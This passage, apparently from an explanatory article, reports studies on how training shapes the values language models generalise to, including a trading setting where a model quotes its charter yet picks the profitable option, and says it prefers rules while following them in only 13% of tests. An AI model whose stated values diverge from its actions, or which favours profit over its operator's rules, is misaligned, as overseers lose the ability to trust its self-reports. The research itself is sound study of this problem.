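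In a second invented setting, models were trained on documents about "Python 4", a fictional version of the programming language, and then fine-tuned on code that used four of its new rules. As fine-tuning continued, they made less use of four other rules that were missing from the code. Use of these rules fell from 75% to 50% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 48% to 9% in a smaller Gemma model. The models may have been forgetting the documents. They may also have treated the code as representative of the language and inferred that the missing rules don't apply. A developer who meant the four demonstrated rules as a sample of the whole set would want the models to infer that the other rules apply too.

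#### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses and a scoring system rewards the good ones. Training this way can change which motive the model learns, even if the rewarded choices are as ambiguous as the earlier examples.

Baines and colleagues compared the methods on a Gemma 4 model. After fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, the model that had read the charter followed it 34 percentage points more often than a control model. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points, and both models chose profit more often than not. When the model reasoned in writing, it often considered the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, but then picked the cheapest crew. It could still recall the charter, so the training seems to have affected whether the model followed it.

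### Training on beneficial traits

Narrow examples can also produce broadly good behaviour. OpenAI researchers tested this in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026). They wrote realistic conversations to assess 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm, in 12 domains, including health, law and engineering. In one, the model is asked about a medical study that it cited earlier but can't verify, and it is rewarded for retracting the claim.

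These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data, and ordinary data made up the rest. A comparison model was trained with the same amount of computing power on ordinary data alone. The model trained on the conversations did better than the comparison model on 44 of 53 other evaluations, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

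The most relevant test trained a model on beneficial conversations that were all about health. The model still improved on 17 evaluations outside health, including tests of deception and of cheating on programming tasks. This resembles a learner who has seen only chocolates as examples and correctly includes the warm bath.

The result doesn't show which trait the model learned. A model that cared about being honest would improve on many of these tests, but so might one that had become more careful about anything a grader could criticise. Jagadeesh and colleagues wrote cases where a blanket refusal wouldn't be enough, which rules out the crudest form of caution. Many of the evaluations are internal to OpenAI, so other researchers can't easily check what they measure.

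When further fine-tuning taught the trained model to give bad medical advice, its behaviour outside health also worsened much less than that of a comparison model. But the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, and Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning in general might explain the difference.

These findings need not conflict with those of Baines and colleagues, whose reinforcement learning weakened the intended motive, because the two studies used different rewards. In the trading world, a model could earn full reward by following either motive. Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded responses for showing the intended trait in difficult cases, where a model without it would often lose reward.

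### What a trainer can do

#### Choose examples that separate the levels

The linear model shows how much difference one or two well-chosen examples can make. In the table, the trainer starts with any number of chocolates that should score 1 and then adds other cases.

| Treat | Chocolates only | With a bath that should score 1 | With cheese that should score 1 and a bath that should score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
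| Chocolate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Honey | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Cheese | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Warm bath | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Night with a sick friend | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |

With the bath added as a positive example, the model generalises most of the way to pleasure as such, although its result for the sick friend is still inconclusive. In the last column, where the bath is a near miss, the model generalises to exactly the pleasures of taste.

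A real model will need more than two such cases, and they should vary in other respects. If every negative example involved water, the model might learn to avoid water. The examples also have to separate the value from features that happen to accompany it, which the choices in the Deep Value Benchmark never did. A few conflicting examples can outweigh thousands of ambiguous ones, so the trainer should check the informative examples most carefully.

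#### State the reason

Examples can't cover every case, so the trainer should also explain what they have in common. A model learns more about whether to choose cheese from "Choose chocolate because people enjoy its taste" than from another example of choosing chocolate. The explanation should include worked cases, because the models in the trading world learned much less from descriptions alone.

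The explanation works best with examples. In Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents about its intended traits and then on conversations that showed them. They report that the conversations effectively instilled the traits, even in situations unlike those in training.

#### Test what the model does

A model's description of its values is weak evidence of their level of abstraction. After the 2% of conflicting examples, the charter model still knew the charter's clauses and claimed to prefer rules to profit about as often as before. But it followed the charter in only 13% of the test cases. A developer who only asked the model about its values would have missed the change.

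The tests should therefore include choices that separate the levels and do not appear in the documents or the fine-tuning examples. They should also put the intended choice at a disadvantage, such as a higher price. When Baines and colleagues raised the price of the crew that the charter required, the model trained only on ambiguous examples kept choosing that crew, but the model that had seen the conflicting examples switched to the cheaper crew more often as the price difference grew.
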